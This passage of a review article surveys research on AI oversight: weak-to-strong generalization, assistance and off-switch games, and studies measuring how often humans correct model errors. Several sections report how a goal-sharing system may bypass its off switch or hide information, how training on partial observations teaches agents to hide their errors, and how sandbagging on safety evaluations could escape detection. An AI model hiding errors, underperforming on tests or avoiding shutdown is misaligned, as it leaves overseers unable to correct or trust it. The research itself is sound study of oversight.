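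The random part of the teacher's error disappears, but the systematic part remains. The student's answers are all 30% too close to the average, as the teacher's were, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

The gap between student and teacher also indicates how much the student has gained. On new cases, the average squared difference between their predictions is 0.21, exactly the amount by which the error fell. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) calls this difference the misfit, and describes an earlier result that the gain is at least as large as the misfit. If each possible set of predictions is treated as a point, training picks the point closest to the teacher's labels among those the student can reach. When the reachable points form a convex set that includes the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and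 to the truth meet at 90° or more. By Pythagoras' theorem, the teacher's squared distance from the truth then exceeds the student's by at least the squared distance between student and teacher, which is the misfit. The 2025 paper extends the result to other measures of error, using an unusual training method, and finds that misfit tracks the gain well on real language and image data.

The condition that the student can reach the truth matters most when knowledge overlaps. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two unrelated numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor sees only the first number and gives it as her answer, so her average squared error is 1. The student sees only the second, which doesn't help it predict her labels, so it learns to always answer 0 and its error is 2. The misfit between its answers and her labels is 1, which here is the amount by which its error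 exceeds hers. So an overseer who sees a system depart from her labels can't tell from the size of the gap whether it has corrected her mistakes or discarded what only she knew.

Awano and Suzuki study how a few labels from a weak model can be enough to draw out what a strong model knows. In their setup, earlier training has narrowed the relevant feature down to a subspace with s dimensions, and the weak model's labels indicate which direction within it matters. The number of labels needed grows roughly as s^1.5, so doubling s requires about 2.8 times as many, however many dimensions the whole input has. Under certain conditions, the strong model also keeps its other skills, some of which ordinary fine-tuning would erase. But the theorem requires a weak model that has already found nearly the right direction, and it doesn't guarantee that the strong model will come any closer. The result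 therefore explains how a few weak labels can draw out knowledge more than how a strong model surpasses the weak model that supervises it.

A human overseer's mistakes may be harder to average away than random noise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI agents that do safety research concentrates the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research results are wrong and reviewers catch 90 of those. If training then removes every kind of mistake that reviewers catch, the 10 wrong results that remain are all ones reviewers miss, and the 90% detection rate measured before training no longer applies. The paper still considers generalisation and scalable oversight the leading candidates for training such agents.

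### Models that specialise in oversight

Another way to inform the overseer is to give her an assistant trained on data about the system. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for this at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. The assistant would first learn from a large collection of experiments on one "subject model", then practise on oversight tasks with checkable answers, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language.

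For example, an overseer might want to know when a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Steinhardt turns this question into a short program. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the subject model twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another AI model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a gap. The assistant learns to predict which kinds of task will produce a gap, and the overseer can check its predictions by running the program herself.

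The training labels come from running such programs, so nobody has to know the answers in advance. Steinhardt argues that this data can never be wrong, and conjectures that every well-defined question about oversight can be put in this form. If so, an assistant could learn things about a model that no person knows, without learning to simulate a person's beliefs about it.

But the labels are correct only about what the program measures. If the subject model underperforms in a way that the rating model can't detect, the program will correctly report that the ratings didn't fall, and the assistant will learn to say there is no problem. The overseer would then depend on the rating model's knowledge instead of her own. The method also works best for questions about how a model behaves, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment. To learn whether the diamond is still in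 the vault, the program would need a measurement that the system can't fake, or a way to read the answer from the model's internal calculations.

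## What if only the human knows what is wanted and only the system knows the facts?

An overseer may lack facts she needs to judge the system's work, while the system has those facts but doesn't know what she wants. This is probably the most common way for human and AI knowledge to overlap, and neither side can choose well without the other. The payroll agent, for example, didn't know that the staff wanted payslips they could read.

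### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of a person and an AI system who share a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version. Both parties receive the same reward, which depends on what happens and on a parameter θ, known only to the person, that describes her preferences. The system starts with probabilities for θ and updates them as it watches her act.

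Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human can get better results by acting differently than she would on her own. Suppose she books one flight herself and the system books the next twenty. If the cheapest flight is direct and she takes it, the system can't tell whether she cares about price or about avoiding a change of planes. If she wants direct flights, she may gain in the long run by picking a more expensive one, which shows the system that price isn't what matters to her.

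In this version, both parties see the whole state of the world, so only θ is hidden from the system. A single planner who sees what they both see but doesn't know θ can therefore solve the game for both of them. The planner gives the system an action and the human a rule, such as "go left if you want tea and right if you want coffee". She applies the rule, and the planner learns about θ from what she does. Computer scientists call this kind of single-agent problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and have standard methods for solving it.

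The number of possible rules grows quickly. Five actions and ten possible goals give 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the work by an exponential factor by using the human's full information. She knows both θ and everything the system knows, so one can work out her best action for each goal separately.

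This shortcut fails when the system has private observations too. The planner must then also give the system a rule that covers everything it might have seen, and the best rule for each party depends on the other's. If the system makes ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible records. Even if it only chooses between two actions at the end, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that planning for two or more parties with private observations is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case. Emmons and colleagues point out that assistance games with private observations are just as hard in general. If the two parties share everything they see, the game becomes a POMDP again, and solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

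### The off-switch game

A system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the system's uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

In their game, a system is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Only the human knows U, but the system's objective is to do whatever is best for her.

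Suppose the system thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the system waits, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 8. In general, the system's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the system thinks U could be either above or below zero.

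The result depends on the human deciding well. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is still worth 5.2, but if she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the system does better to act at once. That threshold falls as the system becomes more confident. A system that is 99% sure the action is good will bypass her if she is wrong more than about 3% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out what the system will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

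Developers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything, because a system that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the system might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself.

The human in this game knows everything the system knows and also knows her own preferences, so the system's knowledge is nested in hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two might instead know different things about the world. Later researchers designed a new game to study this case.

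### When a helpful system avoids the off switch

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the human and the system each a private observation. The system again acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides using only what she has seen. The two still share a payoff, the human is perfectly rational, and asking her does not reduce that payoff.

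In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The system has code that suits either the older version ("legacy") or the newer one ("modern"), and only it knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
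|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects to lose 1 on average by running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects to gain 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The best plan is for the system to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. Legacy code yields 1 on average and modern code 2.5, so the overall average is 1.75.

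The system shares the user's goals completely, yet it acts without asking her half the time. On version 2.0, it even runs legacy code that she would have refused if she had known what it was. But if it also asked about legacy code, she could no longer tell from its question that the code was modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal for the system when the human knows everything it knows. When the system knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. Full communication has similar effects. If the system can tell the user which code it has, it can always ask, and the average payoff rises to 2. If the user can tell the system which version she has, it never needs to ask.

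Garber and colleagues show that partial communication can make the system ask less often. Suppose a system has one of three clean-up scripts and the user has one of four computers. Each knows only which one they have, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
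| Computer 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the system should always ask. The user agrees only on computer 4, and the average payoff is 2.5. If the system can attach one of two labels to its question, it does best to ask about A with one label and B with the other, and to run C without asking. The average is then 3.25. If it asked about C too, C would have to share a label with A or B. The user would then refuse C on computer 3, where it works, and the average would fall to 3.17. With a third label, the system can go back to always asking, and the average is 3.58. Limited communication can therefore lead the system to ask less often, because its questions about A and B are more useful when C doesn't share their labels.

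Giving the human more information, or the system less, can also make the system ask less often. This can happen even if the human ignores what the system's decision to ask reveals.

Avoiding the off switch may do harm even when it gives the human the highest payoff in a model like this. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, so a system that maximised it could bypass her in cases where she would want to step in.

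### Why a helpful system might hide information

Emmons and colleagues study a more general assistance game, in which both parties can have private observations and affect what the other sees. They ask whether a system that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with her observations.

An action interferes if another action available to the system would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense. The system has no private information if its observations are a function of hers.

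One reason for a system to interfere with what its user sees is to pass on information that only it has. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Three are available, but only one works with her other software. The system knows which one but can't tell her, though it can remove items from the list. She has a one in three chance of choosing correctly from the full list, and is certain to if the system removes the two that won't work. The system no longer has this reason to interfere if it has no private information or can send her messages freely. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that users might not understand them.

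A system might also interfere with what the user sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she picks one of two machines for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors, and getting her favourite brand is worth 1. Later the system has to choose between another such machine and one built around graphics chips, and getting her preferred type is worth 10. If the system doesn't know which type she prefers, it will be right half the time, so the two choices are worth 6 on average. But if it mislabels one of today's machines as having graphics chips, her choice reveals which type she prefers. Even if she then gets her favourite brand only half the time today, the average total rises to 10.5. The system doesn't need to mislabel anything if she can tell it her preferences. In theory, the two could also agree on a code in which picking the first machine meant "I prefer graphics chips", but people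 are unlikely to choose machines that way.

The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the better setting and the size of the gap, while a short summary gives only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that the human is "Boltzmann-rational", which means she is more likely to choose wrongly when the options seem close. With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time if the gap is 7 but only 73% if it is 1, for an average of 3.86 points. With the summary, she expects a gap of 4, picks correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93 points. The system should show her the summary, even though neither she nor the system has any private information. A human who always picked the option she expected to be better would do equally well with either document.

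In simulations, a system helped a person choose among five products. Each product's value had one part that only the person could see and another that the system might see. When the system had no private observations, hiding products from the person lowered the average payoff. Hiding helped more as the system had more private observations, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the person knew about it. When the person chose almost at random, the system did best by hiding all but one product.

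These results seem to conflict with a basic rule of decision theory, that free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off on average, because the user with the CUDA list does better when the system removes part of it. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the system's whole policy instead of a single action. The shorter list is less informative than the full one if she knows only that some versions are missing, but if she knows that the system removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can infer that the remaining ones will.

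They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the system doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If the system could switch to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world, the human could garble the extra information herself and act as before, so the two would do no worse. This extends the rule about free information to two parties with the same goal. But the result guarantees only that such a pair exists, and the human's policy may be as unnatural as the code for choosing machines.

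### Training on what the human can see

The results on off switches and interference all assume that the system shares the human's goals, unlike the self-interested senders in the economists' models. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, such a system turns on error logging before it installs software, so that the user will know whether to run an experiment that needs the software. Training can instead teach a system to keep such information from the user.

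*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences) when those people see only part of what the system does. In the paper's model, the human sees a log, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whatever she believes was better. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it selects the behaviour that looks best to her on average.

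Suppose the selected behaviour is not the best one, and the best one doesn't look best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what she sees, the selected behaviour must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better than the best behaviour, and she overestimates it more than she overestimates the best behaviour. In "overjustification", she underestimates it less than she underestimates the best behaviour, but it is worth less.

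Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation. Suppose an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, which works half the time. Success is worth 11 in total, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5. Installing the driver without trying CUDA is worth 1. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or didn't try, so she values the result at −2. An agent that logs its errors is worth 3.5 on average, and she values it correctly. An agent that hides them is worth 3 on average, but she values it at 4.5, so the agent learns in training to hide its errors. Logging errors would look better to her only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a log that didn't mention CUDA meant a hidden failure.

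An example of overjustification shows that more suspicion doesn't always help. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can try to add a package called NumPy, which again works half the time. By default, the log records only failures. A success with nothing in the log is worth 5, a success with a long log that the human doesn't want is worth 4, a failure is worth -1, and not trying is worth 0.

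| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks if she thinks silence means success 10% of the time | How it looks if she thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to produce long logs to prove that it did the work if the human is suspicious, and to skip the work if she is trusting.

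Developers might try to correct for this by modelling what she can see and how she interprets it. In the NumPy example, that is enough to recover her true preferences. Suppose they know that she thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success, and her choices show that she values a silent log at 0.5 and not trying at 0. A quiet success must therefore be worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Her choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she considers them equally likely, her feedback fits the true values of 11 for each, but it fits equally well with 111 for success with errors hidden and −89 for success with errors not hidden. An agent that learned the second pair of values would hide its errors.

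Lang and colleagues give a general condition for the correction to work. Suppose G assigns a value to each possible course of events, and BG is the average value she expects after seeing each possible log. Her choices determine G, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, exactly when every change to the rewards that alters G also alters BG. If this condition holds, small errors in the developers' model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the values they infer.

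In tests with a simulated human on four versions of these examples, standard training missed the best behaviour in all four, while corrected training found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous.

With real people, developers would have to know what each person believes after seeing each log, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the human ask the system about what she can't see. Her feedback would then be only as good as the system's answers, so this would require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

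## How much do people know that current models do not?

An overseer can improve on a system's judgement only if she knows something it doesn't. To find out how often people know something a model doesn't, researchers give both the same questions and check their answers against an answer key. Three linked studies, all involving Rishub Jain, used tasks that resemble oversight, such as checking facts and spotting deception. People correctly answered many of the questions the models got wrong, but the researchers could seldom predict which ones, and some of the people's correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

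### Corrections and coin flips

Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 60 correctly, with both right on 50. Only the person is right on 10% of the questions, which is the correction share, and only the system is right on another 20%. Shi and colleagues call the 10% the opportunity and the 20% the risk, because switching from the system's answers to the person's would gain the 10% and lose the 20%. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either party has one, would score 80%. Its gain over the more accurate party always equals the smaller of the two shares.

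These figures are an upper limit on what anyone could gain by choosing between the two sets of answers. They don't prove that the person knows anything, as the earlier example with random flips showed. If the questions were yes-or-no and she answered each by tossing a coin, the correction share would rise to about 15% and the perfect router's score to 85%.

### A test for private information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether people's predictions contain information about the outcome that isn't in an algorithm's inputs.

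1. Find pairs of cases that look identical to the algorithm because all its inputs are the same.
2. For each pair, decide at random whether to swap the person's two predictions, leaving the true outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting set of predictions.
4. Repeat this many times. If the real predictions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the person was using information the algorithm didn't have.

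Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each one. A standard risk score, based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, also predicts who needs hospital care. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. However, it would have sent home 27% of those who needed hospital care, while the doctors sent home about 1%.

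The researchers then took 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2, and left the number of errors unchanged in the other 956. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, swaps should have added errors about as often as they removed them. The doctors may also have asked patients about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse and don't count towards the score.

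This experiment tests for nested knowledge as defined earlier, with the nine facts as the system's signal. The result means that no algorithm restricted to those facts could capture what the doctors knew, but a system that read the whole medical record might. Researchers can also run the test with only a model's final answer as its signal, though a positive result then means less, for the reason given earlier.

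The test is harder to interpret when people's decisions affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, whose help may change how students do. Showing that advisers picked the right students requires a link between help and later results, but that link isn't enough, since the help might have worked equally well for anyone.

Identical cases are also rare when the input is an image or a long text. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group cases that a whole class of algorithms can't usefully tell apart, and check whether people can. One group contained 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, for whom all eight algorithms diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung from a chest X-ray. The reported rates imply that 106 of them had the condition and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but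 wrongly cleared 17 of the 106. A patient's chance of having the condition was therefore 72% given the algorithms' diagnosis alone, 79% if the radiologist agreed with it and 49% if the radiologist disagreed.

The radiologist clearly added information, but following the radiologist in this group would have given only one more right answer, 107 instead of 106. The radiologist's second reading, like the 70% overseer's opinion of a 90% system, matters mostly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

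In this experiment the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no information about the patients that the algorithms lacked and must have read the images differently. The answer key was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the tested radiologists' apparent advantage could come from habits that radiologists share.

### Where combining answers worked

None of the three linked studies ran this kind of test, but the first comes close. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI fact-checker and crowd workers could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and produced up to 50 verdicts per sentence. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, while crowd workers were right 75.1%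 of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

The people did better than the model on the sentences it was least sure about. On the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked about as well as any on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

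This is fairly good evidence of overlapping knowledge. The people's answers beat the model's verdicts in that group, which shouldn't have happened if the answers added nothing to the model's verdict and confidence. Another possible explanation is that the verdicts leaned one way and a simple adjustment would have helped as much. Both the people and the model could search the web, so the people may have found different evidence or judged it better.

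Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of showing raters the model's work. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but no verdict, were right 79.3% of the time on sentences the model got right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. They were right 64.0% of the time on sentences the model got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but made raters significantly worse than unaided ones when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, made no clear difference either way.

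With enough raters to take majority votes, the evidence-only version raised accuracy on the 280 sentences to 84.5% and overall accuracy to 91.3%. But the benefit of assistance disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals scored 82.7% without help and routing reached 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and raters who saw the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who had no help.

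### Harder and more varied tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, extended the approach in May 2026 to 1,886 items, ranging from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and about 420 crowd workers also gave answers. The researchers dropped 300 items that were too easy for the model and measured results on 952 of the rest. The model scored 68.9%, and human majorities scored 49.9%. The correction share was 8.9%, and the reverse share was about 28%.

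Routing raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about four items, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. People often struggled with the same questions as the model. On 122 of the items the model was least confident about, it scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%. On the deception tasks, using the model's confidence to choose between a right answer and a wrong one would have worked about half the time, which is about as good as guessing.

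The third study, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, covers 3,957 safety-relevant items, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%, and the most common answer among three raters scored 62.5%. The raters' answer was right and the model's wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router, which would pick the right answer whenever either had it, would therefore have scored 78.0%. Figures for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were similar.

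The two models' errors were also more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (0.41). On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall.

These figures don't establish how much the people knew, because guessing also lowers the correlation between errors. In one set of tasks, raters chose the better of two AI replies, and the answer key was the choice made by the user from the original conversation. On the test items, people matched that user 46% of the time and Sonnet did so 53% of the time, both close to chance. The correction share for these tasks was still 17%, well above the study's average.

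People correctly refused 48 unsafe requests to a household robot that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people allowed. But people also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe request that people accepted. Some of the 48 corrections may therefore reflect greater caution rather than a better sense of which requests were dangerous.

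On questions about different cultures, each with several proposed answers to mark true or false, people had the advantage mainly when Sonnet marked more than one answer as true. In those cases, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet was right in 23. The answer key almost always had exactly one true answer, so telling Sonnet this might have produced many of the same corrections without human help.

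Researchers could separate knowledge from luck and caution by grouping items on which the model gave the same answer with the same confidence, then checking whether people's unaided answers predict the truth within each group.

### Why routing gained so little

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet, test items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
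| Human majority, unaided | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Best routing between them | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Perfect router | – | about 78% | 79.1% |

Routing helps only if people correct more errors than they introduce on the items they receive. The October study tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human or assisted answers. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

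A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how often its answers agree, but a model can be consistently wrong. On 39 of the unsafe robot requests where people were right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the router kept that answer. Gemini did this on 18.

Sending more items to people didn't solve the problem. One rule for Sonnet sent people 83 more items than a simpler rule did, all ones where the three raters had given different answers. This corrected 17 errors and introduced 16. With Gemini, the same kind of rule always chose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

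Shi and colleagues also asked a language model to route each question by its content, using patterns from the May study. For example, they told it to send people conversations involving emotional manipulation and to keep audits of technical work for the AI. On average this did no better than the AI alone, so people's strengths in one collection of tasks didn't carry over reliably to the next.

Most of the roughly one-point gain with Sonnet came from factual questions, including those about cultures. On a set of questions that required web searches, routing raised Sonnet's score from 81.2% to 86.2%. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on those questions, so a second model would have been more useful there than the raters.

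### When help makes the overseer more like the system

Besides routing, the October study tested ways of helping raters. In one test, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without its confidence. Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. The correction share therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the perfect router's score from 78% to about 72%.

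In another version, Gemini split each task into steps, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the others to the rater. This raised raters' overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered their accuracy on items Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. An overseer can thus get better at a task while becoming less useful as a check on the system, because her answers increasingly repeat the system's. This kind of help pushes overlapping knowledge towards nested knowledge.

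One item shows how this can undo the benefit of routing. An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving tips from an insider and disclosed the tips in its report to its manager. The answer key labeled the report honest for that reason, and all three unaided raters agreed. Three other raters saw suggestions from Sonnet, including the argument that the agent was trying to obscure its real reason for the trade. All three called the report deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unaided raters. Sonnet made the same mistake, but its confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to people. The assisted raters would then have repeated an error that the unaided raters would have corrected.

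The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers ran the assisted and unaided conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models used for comparison could on two sets of factual questions. On one of these sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered raters' accuracy by 26 points.

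In the May study, raters who saw the model's two most likely answers did 17.4 points better on items the model got right and showed no significant change on items it got wrong. Seeing the answers therefore didn't always stop raters from correcting the model, but it didn't reliably help them do so either. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study, or asking for their judgement before they see any advice.

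### Other human-AI teams

Disappointing results of this kind are common. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro et al. of 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Teams tended to outperform both members when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. They lost accuracy on decisions but did better at creating content.

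All three linked studies involve judgements, and in each the model was more accurate than the people, so one would expect small gains based on the meta-analysis. The fact-checking study found a larger gain because the model's confidence could be used to identify a group of sentences on which people were more accurate than the model.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people who could talk to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy makes good use of overlapping knowledge, but it helps less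 as models learn more of what those people know.

Letting people check a model's answers doesn't always protect them from its mistakes. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### How far the figures apply

The raters in all three studies were crowd workers, and specialists might correct more of a model's errors in their own fields. The October study's 12.7% also isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because its researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%. They dropped two tests of whether models can spot hidden sabotage or cheating because a model already scored about 96% on them.

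Mistakes in the answer keys could inflate the correction share too. The researchers required the keys to be at least 90% accurate, so some answers may be wrong. If a key is wrong and the model is right, a rater who makes the same mistake as the key counts as having corrected the model.

Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these studies. The correction share can't exceed a model's error rate, so if a model scored 95% on the same items, people could correct at most 5% of its answers. But an answer key can't cover what an overseer herself wants from a system, and Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI on that subject.

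## What do disagreements among human experts show?

Specialists may know things that neither crowd workers nor AI models know, but they often disagree with one another. An overseer who relies on them needs to know why they disagree.

Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia because they have different evidence. For example, only the doctor who thinks it is pneumonia may have heard about the patient's cough. The doctors can resolve this kind of disagreement by talking, provided they can put what they know into words. The overseer should get them to share their evidence before she picks a side.

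The doctors may also have the same evidence and read it differently. Both have seen a faint shadow on the X-ray, but only one thinks it looks like pneumonia. Talking helps if one can point out something the other missed, but the more confident doctor may persuade the other even when wrong. It can be safer for the overseer to ask several doctors separately and take a majority vote, which works best when their mistakes are independent.

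Finally, the doctors may start from different assumptions. One might assume that half of such patients have pneumonia, and the other that a tenth do. Even if they agree the X-ray is three times as likely to look this way in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, the first will put the probability of pneumonia at 75% and the second at 25%. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a common prior. Talking helps only if it leads them to evidence about which assumption fits this patient. If they disagree about values, such as how likely pneumonia must be to justify antibiotics, there may be no evidence that would settle the matter. The overseer then has to decide whose assumptions or values to use, and averaging the two opinions would only hide that choice.

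### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest conditions in 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, or both. The model was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays and used only the image, so it lacked the clinical history. Most radiologists saw each patient once, but 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI's predictions, which showed how the predictions changed their assessments.

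Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the probabilities that five experienced chest specialists gave and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect diagnosis scores 1, it scored 0.85. The best combination of its predictions and the radiologists' scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions added useful information. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the panel's verdict.

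The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were themselves unsure and harmed those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. This mistake alone would have made the AI less useful but not harmful. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

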